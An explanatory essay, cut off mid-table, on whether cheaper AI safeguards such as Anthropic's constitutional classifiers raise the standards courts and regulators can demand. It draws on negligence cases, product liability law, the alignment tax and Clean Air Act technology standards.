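# Whether cheaper technical safeguards change what safety standards regulators can demand

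## How safety standards are set and what a safeguard costs

A safety standard is the level of protection that a court, a regulator or an industry code requires of people whose work can hurt others. A safeguard is a technical measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a guard on a saw or a filter on a chatbot. Judges and officials usually want to know what a safeguard costs and whether it works before they require it, so standards may rise as safeguards become cheaper and better proven, though this is uncertain. This matters to people working on the safety of advanced AI because they have some choice over which safeguards to make cheaper.

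In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced constitutional classifiers, programs that monitor users' questions and a model's answers and block exchanges that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they raised computing costs by 23.7%. In January 2026 the company described a new version that adds about 1%. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version screens every exchange with a check that needs very little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more.

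Suppose that in 2027 someone does serious damage with a rival company's model that lacks such a safeguard. Can the victims argue that the rival should have had one? Could a regulator have required every developer to install one? Would either answer have been different at 23.7%?

### Three routes to a standard

Courts set safety standards after harm has occurred. Common-law countries such as the United States and Britain impose a general duty of reasonable care, even without an AI-specific law, and a company that breaches it is liable for the harm it causes. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), AI developers already face considerable liability risk from how they build, store and release their systems. To decide what care was reasonable, judges and juries consider precedent, expert opinion, statutes and industry practice. They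 also compare the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm, a comparison lawyers call the Hand formula.

This route has gaps. A victim has to show that the developer's conduct led to the injury, which is hard when several companies and a criminal acted in between. Most viable claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years. A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

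A regulator writes its rule beforehand and can punish a breach even if no one is harmed. That makes regulation the better tool for very large or widely scattered harms, and van der Merwe and colleagues would choose it over liability if they could have only one. But the regulator has to know enough to write the rule and keep it up to date, and the companies usually know far more than it does. In the United States, such rules for the most advanced AI are still limited. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that the common law largely governs the field for now.

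An industry code is a written set of practices that firms or a standards body agree on. It binds only those who have signed up to it, but it gains wider force when a regulator or a court adopts it. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes an early example from American railways. A trade association, the Master Car Builders, drew up technical standards for couplers and brakes, which federal law had adopted by the early twentieth century. Courts then treated those standards as the minimum for reasonable conduct. The European Union's AI Act also gives technical standards legal effect. Under Article 40, a developer that conforms to the Act's "harmonised" standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

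Courts give codes less weight than regulators do. In the reported American cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, defendants almost never won just because they had followed a standard, and rarely lost just because they had departed from one. In the classic precedent, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court ruled against the owners of tugboats that carried no radio receivers, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

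Courts are likely to be even more cautious about AI codes at first, because governments and companies are writing them before there is much record of accidents or engineering experience. Earlier codes mostly followed years of both. Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to use AI codes as evidence, for instance of what was feasible, and not as a definition of the developer's duty. Several of the best-known codes also deal with management, meaning how a company should identify risks, test its systems and keep records, so a developer could follow one faithfully without ever running a classifier.

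People in AI policy sometimes use "safety standard" in a narrower sense. *Safety standards*, an essay proposing a framework for AI regulation, defines one as a policy with a triggering condition and obligations, which a laboratory either accepts voluntarily or must follow by law. Its example is a model capable of autonomous replication, whose developer would have to spend at least 5% of the training costs on security audits over a month before deployment. Because this rule fixes the amount spent, if audits get cheaper, the same 5% buys more auditing and protection can rise without anyone amending the rule. If the rule instead fixed a result, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, the developer could keep the saving.

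### What cost can change

The claim that cheap safeguards raise standards conflates three questions: what a regulator may legally require, what it chooses to require, and which safeguards a court will consider unreasonable to omit.

A regulator's legal power comes from its statute. If the statute limits the regulator to feasible measures, or tells it to weigh costs against benefits, cheaper safeguards can expand what it may require. A rule requiring classifiers might fail in court if they add 23.7% overhead but survive if they add 1%. If the statute contains no such limit, the regulator can require a safeguard whatever its price.

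An agency with the power to require a safeguard also needs staff, political support and some confidence that it understands the danger before it can use that power. It may have none of these when the safeguard gets cheaper. The lower price removes one of the companies' objections, but they may have others.

A court rules only on the cases people bring to it. When somebody sues over an injury, the court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care on the facts of that case. The cost of a safeguard bears directly on that decision, but the case may end before the court reaches it. Constitutional classifiers protect against deliberate misuse by a third party, and a judge who thinks the misuse was unforeseeable may end the case without considering what a classifier costs. American states have split on this issue in suits against gun manufacturers over shootings, and van der Merwe and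 colleagues think they could split over AI too.

Hurwitz and Lu found that courts are wary of using a later standard to prove what people knew earlier, but more willing to accept it as evidence that a safer design was feasible. By the same logic, Anthropic's January 2026 figures should help a plaintiff injured in 2027 more than one injured in 2025.

Regulators and courts can therefore reach different conclusions about the same safeguard. A regulator might have the power to require a classifier and decide against it, and a jury might still find a developer negligent for not having one, since courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A regulator could also require classifiers in a state where no court would hear the victim's claim.

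### What a safeguard costs

The 1% in Anthropic's announcement is the cost of computation. A developer that adds a safeguard may pay in several other ways, some of which Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, tried to sort out around the end of 2022 in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A fuller list would be:

- Computation. The extra calculation a safeguard adds each time a model runs is its inference overhead. It is a percentage of the cost of the model under guard, so the 1%, which Anthropic worked out for its large Claude Opus 4.0 model, would probably be higher if the same classifiers stood in front of a small, cheap one.
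- False refusals, meaning harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks. Anthropic's first version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and the new one refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Per million harmless requests, that is a drop from about 3,800 annoyed users to about 500.
- Lost capability. A safer model may do some tasks worse. Leike suggested pricing this by the extra computation needed to win the performance back: if the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the cost is 100%.
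- Delay. For GPT-3, Leike's team needed about nine months to turn the raw model into one that followed instructions acceptably. By the time he wrote, they could do it in three.
- Staff and development, including researchers' time and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop. Most of this doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it weighs more on a small developer than on a large one.
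- Disclosure of secrets. Outside testing and published safety reports can reveal a company's methods to its rivals. Internal records of a risk can also help a plaintiff to prove negligence, and Ramakrishnan worries that this discourages developers from investigating risks at all.

A safeguard can do well on one of these and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates performance, cost and date. It rates training an AI to hold human values, for example, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but likely to be ready late. Better engineering can reduce most of the costs on the list, but it does much less for disclosure, because part of that cost comes from the law itself.

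Even the computing cost is open to interpretation. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its first classifiers had made the model far more robust with "only minimal additional cost". A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the new version, said that the old version's overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The numbers behind the two descriptions were nearly the same and both descriptions are defensible, but a regulator or jury would have reached a different view of what was affordable depending on which it relied on. The developer is often the only party able to produce such figures.

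Cost is also different from maturity, which is how far a safeguard has been shown to work reliably outside the laboratory, at scale and in other firms' hands. Instructions telling a model to refuse dangerous requests cost almost nothing and are easy to get around, while a nuclear reactor's containment building is expensive and well understood. Anthropic's new classifiers are cheap, and the evidence for their maturity is good but narrow. People recruited by the company spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and it ran for a month on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a "shadow" deployment, in which a system usually scores live conversations without acting on them. Anthropic did all of this on its own models, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on another developer's.

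The distinction matters legally because a defendant can argue either that a safeguard cost too much or that nobody knew whether it would work for them. The first argument fails once the price has fallen, but the second can hold at any price. Early car manufacturers argued that seat belts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary, plaintiffs replied that the technology was available, and consensus formed only after decades of use. In Hurwitz and Lu's account of how technical standards acquire legal weight, what changes over time is mainly experience and adoption, and price plays little part.

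### The alignment tax

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with an otherwise similar unsafe one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this research first appears, describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system, to a maximum tax, where making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness and the choice is between unsafe AI and none.

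Real cases mostly fall in between, although the tax can be negative. Leike reported that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the smaller model had been trained to help them. This result is encouraging for training models to follow instructions, but, as Leike noted, it doesn't carry over to safeguards designed to refuse requests.

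Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it. Paying it may require persuading individual developers or, as the EA Forum's entry on the term adds, coordination that lets a group of them pay together. Reducing it means either advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that, in this scheme, part of the job of policy work is to improve our ability to pay.

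A binding safety standard is one way of getting everyone to pay. Making classifiers forty times cheaper is a way of reducing the tax. On paper these are separate projects for separate people, and the question is whether success at reducing the tax leads courts and regulators to make every developer pay what remains. There are broadly four positions:

- Cheapness raises standards, because courts find it unreasonable to leave out a safeguard that costs little and works, and regulators meet less resistance when they require it.
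- Strict rules come first and create the cheapness, because a company has little reason to invest in a safeguard that its competitors can do without.
- Cost is seldom the real obstacle, because standards stay low mainly for want of political will, knowledge of the danger or proof of harm.
- Cheap safeguards can weaken or freeze a standard, because regulators settle for the measure that is easy to require and companies lose their reason to go beyond it.

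Leike's view of the market lends some support to setting strict rules first. He thought even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive for a company whose customers could easily switch, and that companies in a highly competitive market could not bear a large tax unless someone enforced standards on all of them. The worry about freezing safety practice has a legal basis, since van der Merwe and colleagues warn that shielding developers from liability whenever they meet a set standard could "ossify" it while the field is still young.

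History can help to separate these positions, because researchers can check whether a safeguard's price fell before or after the rule requiring it. If a safeguard stayed cheap for years while nobody required it, that would be evidence that cost was not the main obstacle. Freezing is harder to rule out, since a standard that rose because a safeguard became cheap could still get stuck at the new level.

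## The case that courts expect a safeguard once it is cheap

Negligence law offers the best support for the claim that cheap safeguards raise legal standards. American law teachers usually explain how courts decide what care was reasonable with the Hand formula, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a case about a sunken barge. If courts follow it, a developer that leaves out a safeguard can go from careful to negligent just because the safeguard's price has dropped.

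### The Hand formula

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) arose from an accident in New York harbour in January 1944. The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a pier with five other barges tied outside her. Men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly while moving other barges. All six drifted away, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C* near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee responsible for her had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

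The barge's owner sought compensation from the companies responsible for the tug, and they replied that the owner had been careless too. Hand reviewed a century of decisions about barges left without an attendant and found no general rule. He thought none was possible, because whether the owner is at fault depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who doesn't take those precautions is at fault if B is less than P times L.

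In that form the formula is exact only for a precaution that removes the risk completely, and most don't. Suppose the probability of a loss L is p₀ without the precaution and p₁ with it. Going without costs p₀L on average. Taking the precaution costs B, plus the accidents that still happen, p₁L. So the precaution is worth taking when

B + p₁L < p₀L, or equivalently B < (p₀ − p₁)L.

The left side is the cost of one more precaution and the right side is the harm it averts. Economists call this a marginal comparison, and *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) defines negligence this way. Because p₀ already reflects the defendant's existing precautions, a developer can't answer the claim by pointing to its total safety budget. Nor is it enough for a victim to show that the product was dangerous. Existing precautions also reduce the harm left for a new one to avert. If one filter stops 80% of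 attacks, a second filter of the same quality can stop at most 80% of the rest, which is 16% of the original total.

Suppose a developer's chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone do $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) A filter that stops 80% of such incidents would avert $400,000 of that loss. If the filter costs $2 million a year to run, leaving it out is reasonable. If engineers then bring the cost down to $100,000 a year, the developer is negligent for leaving it out, even though the danger, the filter's effectiveness and the developer's behavior haven't changed.

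| Annual cost of the filter | Incidents it stops | Expected harm averted | Leaving it out is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000,000 | 80% | $400,000 | reasonable |
| $100,000 | 80% | $400,000 | negligent |
| $100,000 | 10% | $50,000 | reasonable |
| $0 | 0% | $0 | reasonable |

Leaving out a filter that stops only 10% of incidents is negligent only if the filter costs less than $50,000, and leaving out one that stops no incidents is never negligent, even if it is free.

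The formula also implies that many cost reductions don't change what a developer must do. Cutting the price of the 80% filter from $2 million to $500,000 is a large engineering success, but the filter still costs more than the $400,000 threshold. Cutting it from $100,000 to $10,000 doesn't matter either, because a developer who omitted the filter at $100,000 was already negligent. And if the potential damage is large enough, the formula may have required the filter even at its original price.

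The burden of a precaution includes more than money. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and the court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic. For an AI filter, the burden would include false refusals. If the $100,000 filter also drove away business worth $400,000, its total cost would be $500,000, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

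### The tugs and their radios

Fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand ruled on a safeguard that was new and cheap. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were each towing three barges of coal from Virginia to New York. At about midnight on the 8th, the tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The weather was fair then, but by noon the next day the wind had risen to a gale. The last barge in each tow began to leak off the New Jersey coast, and both sank.

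The government's weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater on the afternoon of the 8th, and the masters who testified about it had received the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. The master of the *Montrose* said that he would certainly have put in if he had heard it, but his radio was broken. Both tugs had radios, but these belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied them nor checked that they worked.

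In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner argued that coastal shipping companies didn't generally provide radios. Hand rejected this defence. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that courts must make the final decision because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He considered both price and maturity, noting that an adequate set could be had "at small cost" and was "reasonably reliable if kept up". He also thought forecasts mattered more to these tugs than to most vessels, since a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges can't easily get out of trouble. He didn't name a price or make a calculation.

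Writers on AI liability often rely on this case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites it to show that an AI company could be liable for falling short of reasonable practice even if its conduct was common. By the paper's account, tugs commonly had no receiver, and the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo.

According to Hemel, Richard Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, and William Landes and Richard Posner, in a 1987 book, went back to the case record and concluded that Hand had the facts wrong, since at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Epstein called the opinion "a populist manifesto for the tort law". The two sides may disagree partly because they counted different things. Hand looked for shipping lines that equipped their tugs with radios and found only one, but that count would have missed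 the many tugs whose masters bought their own sets.

If the 90% figure is right, the case is weaker evidence that price directly affects what courts require. On that reading, radios became cheap, most tugs acquired them, and the court then held the rest liable, which it could have done under an ordinary rule about custom. Price still mattered, but indirectly, by making radios common. Landes and Posner also observed that later courts citing the case have mostly not followed Hand in rejecting custom as a defence.

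They also objected to Hand's reasoning. If a device costs much less than the harm it prevents, they argued, customers would pay for it, so it is "impossible to understand" why it would not already be customary. Posner, by then a judge, narrowed the point in *Rodi Yachts* (1993). He reasoned that custom deserves respect when the likely victims are the industry's own customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. When the victims are strangers, he agreed with Hand that following custom is no defence. Someone hurt by a criminal who used a chatbot is usually a stranger to its developer, so the AI cases that matter most here fall into this second group.

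Hemel's other answer to the puzzle about customers is that nobody may know whether the device works. In his example a radio costs 7. Without one, a tug has a 10 in 1,000 chance of losing property worth 1,000, an expected loss of 10. The radio might cut the risk to 1 in 1,000 or only to 9 in 1,000, and the owner considers these equally likely. On average it averts a loss of 5, less than its price of 7. The owner could first pay 2 to find out how well radios work. For an owner who bears all the losses, the expected total would then be 11, compared with 12 for buying the radio without finding out and 10 for doing nothing, so the owner does nothing. With a hundred owners, the information would be worth 100 to them collectively, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for it. After an accident, a plaintiff with 1,000 at stake will gladly pay an expert 2. Lawsuits can thus produce evidence about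 safeguards that the industry had no incentive to collect, although Hemel concedes that many end before reaching that question and that courts make mistakes.

If the price of the radio in his example falls from 7 to 4 and nothing else changes, buying it without any research now costs 9 in total, investigating first costs 9.5, and doing nothing still costs 10. The owner should then buy the radio even though nobody has established how well it works. A low price can make up for some missing evidence, as long as there is reason to think the average benefit is substantial.

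### Two medical cases

American courts have deferred to custom more in medicine than in any other field. Pearson, in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases*, describes as "well-nigh universal" the rule that a doctor is negligent only for failing to show the skill and care that reputable, average doctors commonly show. Under that rule, a cheap new test doesn't change what the law requires of doctors until most of the profession has adopted it. Two decisions went further, in different ways.

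In November 1987 LaVerne Thompson, a healthy woman of 36, went to the Washington Hospital Center for elective surgery and suffered permanent brain damage from lack of oxygen. Her lawyers argued that a nurse had put the breathing tube into her oesophagus instead of her windpipe, and that a carbon dioxide monitor, which the hospital had not provided, would have revealed the problem in time. Air from the lungs contains carbon dioxide, and a tube in the oesophagus returns little of it. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990) the District of Columbia's highest court upheld a verdict against the hospital. No binding rule required the monitors in 1987, but several other teaching hospitals were using them, the national society of anaesthesiologists encouraged their use, and the hospital's own anaesthesia department had asked for them, warning that without them the hospital would fall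 below the national standard. The court held that a reasonably prudent hospital may have to do more than the mandatory minimum.

The decision can be criticized for relying on a few leading hospitals and a professional society's encouragement, which are weak evidence of what an ordinary hospital should have had. Its use of the internal request is more troubling, because it counted against the hospital that someone there had seen the problem and tried to fix it. That gives staff a reason not to put such warnings in writing. Most relevant here, the monitor's price played little part in the case. The plaintiff won by showing that comparable hospitals had started using the device and that experts recommended it. A standard emerged while adoption was still partial, but some adoption was necessary.

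*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a clear example of a court requiring a safeguard because it was cheap. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists in Washington State about her contact lenses since 1959. In 1968, when she was 32, they measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed much of her vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, since only about 1 in 25,000 of them has the disease. The state's Supreme Court, relying on *The T.J. Hooper*, still held the doctors negligent as a matter of law. It reasoned that the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, so patients were entitled to it whatever the profession usually did.

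However, the court considered the price of a single test, not the cost of finding each case. If 1 in 25,000 patients has the disease, a hypothetical $10 test costs $250,000 for each case it finds. If it also gives a false alarm for a hypothetical 5% of healthy patients, it sends about 1,250 of them for further examination for every real case. Any test with a noticeable error rate has this problem when the disease is rare. Preventing blindness might be worth all of that, but the court didn't make the comparison. AI classifiers raise the same issue. Requests for help with a biological weapon are a tiny share of traffic, so most of the people a filter blocks may be harmless, and stopping each dangerous request can be expensive even when checking a request costs almost nothing.

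Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard in 1975, but the state's Supreme Court read the new statute narrowly and kept the *Helling* rule in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979). Few courts in other states followed *Helling*. In medicine, at least, courts have rarely required a cheap safeguard that the profession had not already adopted.

### Safer designs for products

Cost has a more settled place in product law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of American law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff normally has to identify the alternative. The court can then consider how much it would have added to production costs and whether it would have made the product less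 useful, harder to maintain or less attractive to buyers. This test is close to the marginal form of the Hand formula, applied to a design instead of a person's conduct. The alternative need not have been on sale, as long as the plaintiff can show that it was practicable, but a competitor's cheap working version is good evidence that it was.

The date of the comparison matters. *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980) concerned Samuel Bailey, who was thrown from his fishing boat in 1973 when it hit a submerged stump. The engine kept running, the boat circled back, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch that stops the engine when the driver leaves the controls. Such switches were easy to buy by the time of the trial, but Bailey had bought the boat in 1971, and the inventor of one of the first switches sold for boats like his didn't start work on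 it until 1972. The Texas Supreme Court held that the jury could hear evidence of what was feasible, including economically, when the boat was sold, and it restored judgment for the seller. The dissent argued that the switch needed no scientific breakthrough, so the industry could have had it earlier if it had tried.

That disagreement matters for any safeguard that is simple in principle but not yet built. Under the majority's approach, an industry can keep the standard low by not developing the alternative. Once someone builds a practical version, manufacturers can no longer defend products sold afterwards by saying that none exists.

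It is unclear how much of this applies to AI in the United States. The *Restatement* is written mainly for tangible goods, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts have most often declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, although there is little case law. Plaintiffs have begun to bring design claims against AI developers. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts could treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took, which would avoid the question of whether software is a product. Courts could still compare that architecture with the safeguards those people had available.

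The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software if the supplier isn't acting commercially. An injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain.

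A manufacturer can escape liability under the Directive by showing that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This development risk defence is narrower than the argument that won *Boatland*, because a manufacturer can't use it to argue that a fix was too expensive or that competitors had none. The European Court of Justice took this approach to the earlier directive in 1997, when it held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, not the industry's usual practice. In 2001 an English judge applied the earlier directive's rules in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. The suppliers had known of the risk but had no way to tell which bags were infected, and the judge held that the defence was not available for a known risk.

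In Europe, the price of a safeguard can still matter indirectly, through the definition of a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and people may come to expect a safeguard that most competing products include. Under the Directive, however, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later.

Unlike *Boatland*, the Directive also holds manufacturers responsible after the sale for software that stays under their control, including for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. AI developers typically run their models on their own servers and can change them at any time. If a serious weakness becomes known and a cheap fix is available, such a developer will find it hard to rely on the model's original release date as a defence. EU countries may withdraw the development risk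 defence in some circumstances, so the outcome could vary between them.

### What happens in real cases

The arithmetic of the Hand formula appears mostly in textbooks. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, points out that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and argues that he never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Standard jury instructions almost never include the formula. Between 1947 and July 2002, federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* only 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from Posner's court.

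So a fall in the price of a safeguard won't affect a jury the way it affects a cost-benefit calculation, but it is less clear that this weakens the case for cheap safeguards. In Wright's view, courts care about who benefits from a risk and who bears it, and people generally think it unjust to endanger others for one's own profit, even if the profit is larger than the expected harm. Companies that do this often have to pay punitive damages. On that view, a jury might well condemn a company for omitting an expensive safeguard even where the formula would excuse the omission, and omitting a cheap one looks worse still. Wright also cites research on British cases that found a "disproportionate-cost" test, under which the burden excuses the defendant only if it is much greater than the risk. Wright's evidence undermines the idea that there is a precise price at which courts start to expect a safeguard,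 but not the claim that they are more likely to expect it as it gets cheaper.

Causation is a more serious obstacle. In *Carroll Towing* the absent bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored him. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision damage. But the bargee could have prevented the sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss. A victim of AI misuse would likewise have to show that the missing filter would probably have stopped the particular attack. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of fraud may never learn that an AI system was involved.

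This requirement makes effectiveness matter twice, first to whether omitting a safeguard was negligent and then to whether the omission caused the injury. If the $100,000 filter in the worked example stops 40% of incidents, it averts $200,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. But courts normally require proof that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and without more specific evidence, 40% doesn't meet that test. The developer could therefore omit a safeguard that is plainly worth its price and lose few cases over it. Courts have relaxed the requirement in some situations, for example by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery, but neither developers nor victims could assume that they would do so here. If a safeguard stops less than half of incidents, making it more effective may increase a developer's liability for omitting it more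 than making it cheaper would.

A different objection is that under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the court never has to decide which safeguards were reasonable. Cheaper safeguards still affect behaviour, because a company that pays for every accident will install a filter as soon as it costs less than the harm it averts. This is the same tipping point as under the Hand formula, but the company acts to save itself money, and no court has declared a standard. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and according to van der Merwe and colleagues, the courts are quite hesitant to extend it.

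Those courts consider, among other factors, how far reasonable care can reduce the risk. As good safeguards become available, it gets harder to argue that advanced AI is dangerous even with reasonable care, which strengthens the case for applying ordinary negligence. Progress on safeguards could therefore raise the standard of care while making the strictest form of liability less likely.

### Who has a reason to improve safeguards

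The argument so far assumes that the cheaper safeguard already exists. Economists have also asked whether negligence law encourages people to invent and use one, and much of what they have found is discouraging.

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts' reliance on custom acts as a tax on innovators. They imagine a doctor who invents a new way of stabilising the heads of accident victims. Out of every thousand patients, it leaves 20 with spinal damage, while the customary method leaves 50 and costs the same. Yet doctors who follow custom may successfully defend all 50 claims, while those who use the new method may have to pay for all 20. Rules of evidence make this worse, because in many states an expert's testimony has to reflect scientific consensus, which a new method doesn't have yet. Parchomovsky and Stein expect large improvements to be adopted anyway,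 but they think the law steers inventors towards small changes to familiar techniques. They propose either dropping the special status of custom and comparing costs with benefits directly, or giving proven innovations the same protection that custom enjoys.

*Torts v. Technology* (2016) disputes the general picture. It argues that American tort law accommodates new technology quite well because it keeps negligence as the usual standard and spares firms liability for risks that nobody could have known about. The two positions are compatible up to a point. A firm may be safe from claims about unknowable dangers and still face more legal risk for using an unfamiliar safeguard than for using a worse one that everybody has. An AI developer would face that added risk if it replaced an established method with a better but unproven one, but would be much less exposed if it used both.

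Courts may also be unable to verify what a new technology costs to adopt, as is often the case with AI safeguards. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) shows that setting the negligence standard in the usual way will then lead firms to adopt too little of the technology or too much. It recommends setting the standard higher or lower than normal, depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm.

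In the 2013 working version of the same article, they also recommend strict liability where the injurer is the one who can adopt a technology that reduces harm. To see why, suppose the developer in the worked example is considering research that would cut the cost of the 80% filter from $2 million to $100,000. Under negligence, it currently pays nothing, because leaving out the $2 million filter is reasonable and the victims bear the loss. If the research succeeded, the developer would have to install the filter or become liable, so the invention would cost it $100,000 a year. Under strict liability, it currently pays $500,000 a year for accidents. After the invention, it would pay $100,000 for the filter and $100,000 for the remaining accidents, saving $300,000 a year.

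If courts expect a safeguard once it is cheap, developers have a reason not to produce cheap safeguards. Developers that would run the filter anyway, for reputation or out of conviction, are an exception, and they might welcome a rule that makes their rivals pay for it too. Outsiders such as universities, governments and firms that sell safeguards don't have this disincentive, because the new duty falls on developers.

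Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni propose that courts base the negligence standard mainly on the safety a firm achieves, not on what it spends. A firm that finds a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety would then keep the saving. If a court instead treated high spending as proof of care, a developer whose classifier adds 1% overhead could look less careful than one whose classifier adds 23.7% and works no better.

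## The case that cheaper technology lets regulators write stricter rules

A court considers the cost of a safeguard only after someone has been hurt and has sued, but a legislature can make a regulator's powers depend on cost in advance. It usually does this through technology-based standards, which are rules whose strictness depends on what the best available or demonstrated technology can achieve, normally with cost taken into account. The US Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act together contain more than a dozen such standards. Under such a statute, the regulator can lawfully demand more when engineers make a safeguard cheaper or show that it works.

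How soon the regulator demands a cheaper safeguard depends on how the legislature drafted the rule. Some rules tighten as the technology improves, while others stay the same until officials rewrite a document, which can take a decade or more.

### The Clean Air Act

Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national emission limits for new factories and power plants. Each limit must reflect what a plant could achieve with the "best system of emission reduction" that the EPA finds "adequately demonstrated", after taking cost into account. A system can therefore be ruled out either because it costs too much or because it hasn't been adequately demonstrated. Plants that meet the limit generally don't have to install that system.

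Limits set this way can differ between industries because their technology differs. In the early 1970s EPA allowed new cement kilns 0.03 grains of dust per cubic foot of exhaust gas, incinerators 0.08 and power plants 0.10. The agency explained that cement kilns had better technology available, namely fabric filters, which nobody had applied to coal-fired boilers or incinerators. The cement companies complained that this was unfair, but in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit replied that EPA only had to show what the cement industry could meet.

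A company that wants to build or expand a large plant in an area where the air is still fairly clean needs a permit that requires the "best available control technology". Section 169 of the Act defines this as the "maximum degree of reduction" that the permitting authority, usually a state agency, finds achievable for that plant after considering "economic impacts and other costs". Under the same definition, the permit cannot allow more pollution than the national limit set under section 111, but it can be stricter if technology has improved since EPA last revised that limit.

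### A worked example of the top-down procedure

Hawkins (1979), in *Guidance for Determining BACT Under PSD*, advised EPA's regional offices on how to make this choice case by case. In 1987 the agency adopted a "top-down" approach, and its draft permitting manual of 1990 divides the work into five steps:

1. List every control available for that kind of plant, including controls used abroad or in similar industries.
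2. Remove the ones that would not work at this plant.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting with the most effective, examine its economic, energy and environmental effects.
5. Choose the most effective control that survives this examination.

The order puts the burden on the applicant. A company that doesn't want the top option has to explain why, and if the reason is money, it normally has to show that its cost per ton of pollution removed would be well above what similar plants have paid.

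Suppose a proposed plant would emit 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without controls, and the authority's recent permits have accepted costs of up to about $10,000 per ton. (The numbers are invented, and real authorities don't always apply a fixed cutoff.) Three controls are technically feasible:

| Control | Tons removed a year | Annual cost | Average cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic unit | 900 | $13.5 million | $15,000 |
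| Chemical injection | 600 | $3 million | $5,000 |
| Modified burners | 400 | $400,000 | $1,000 |

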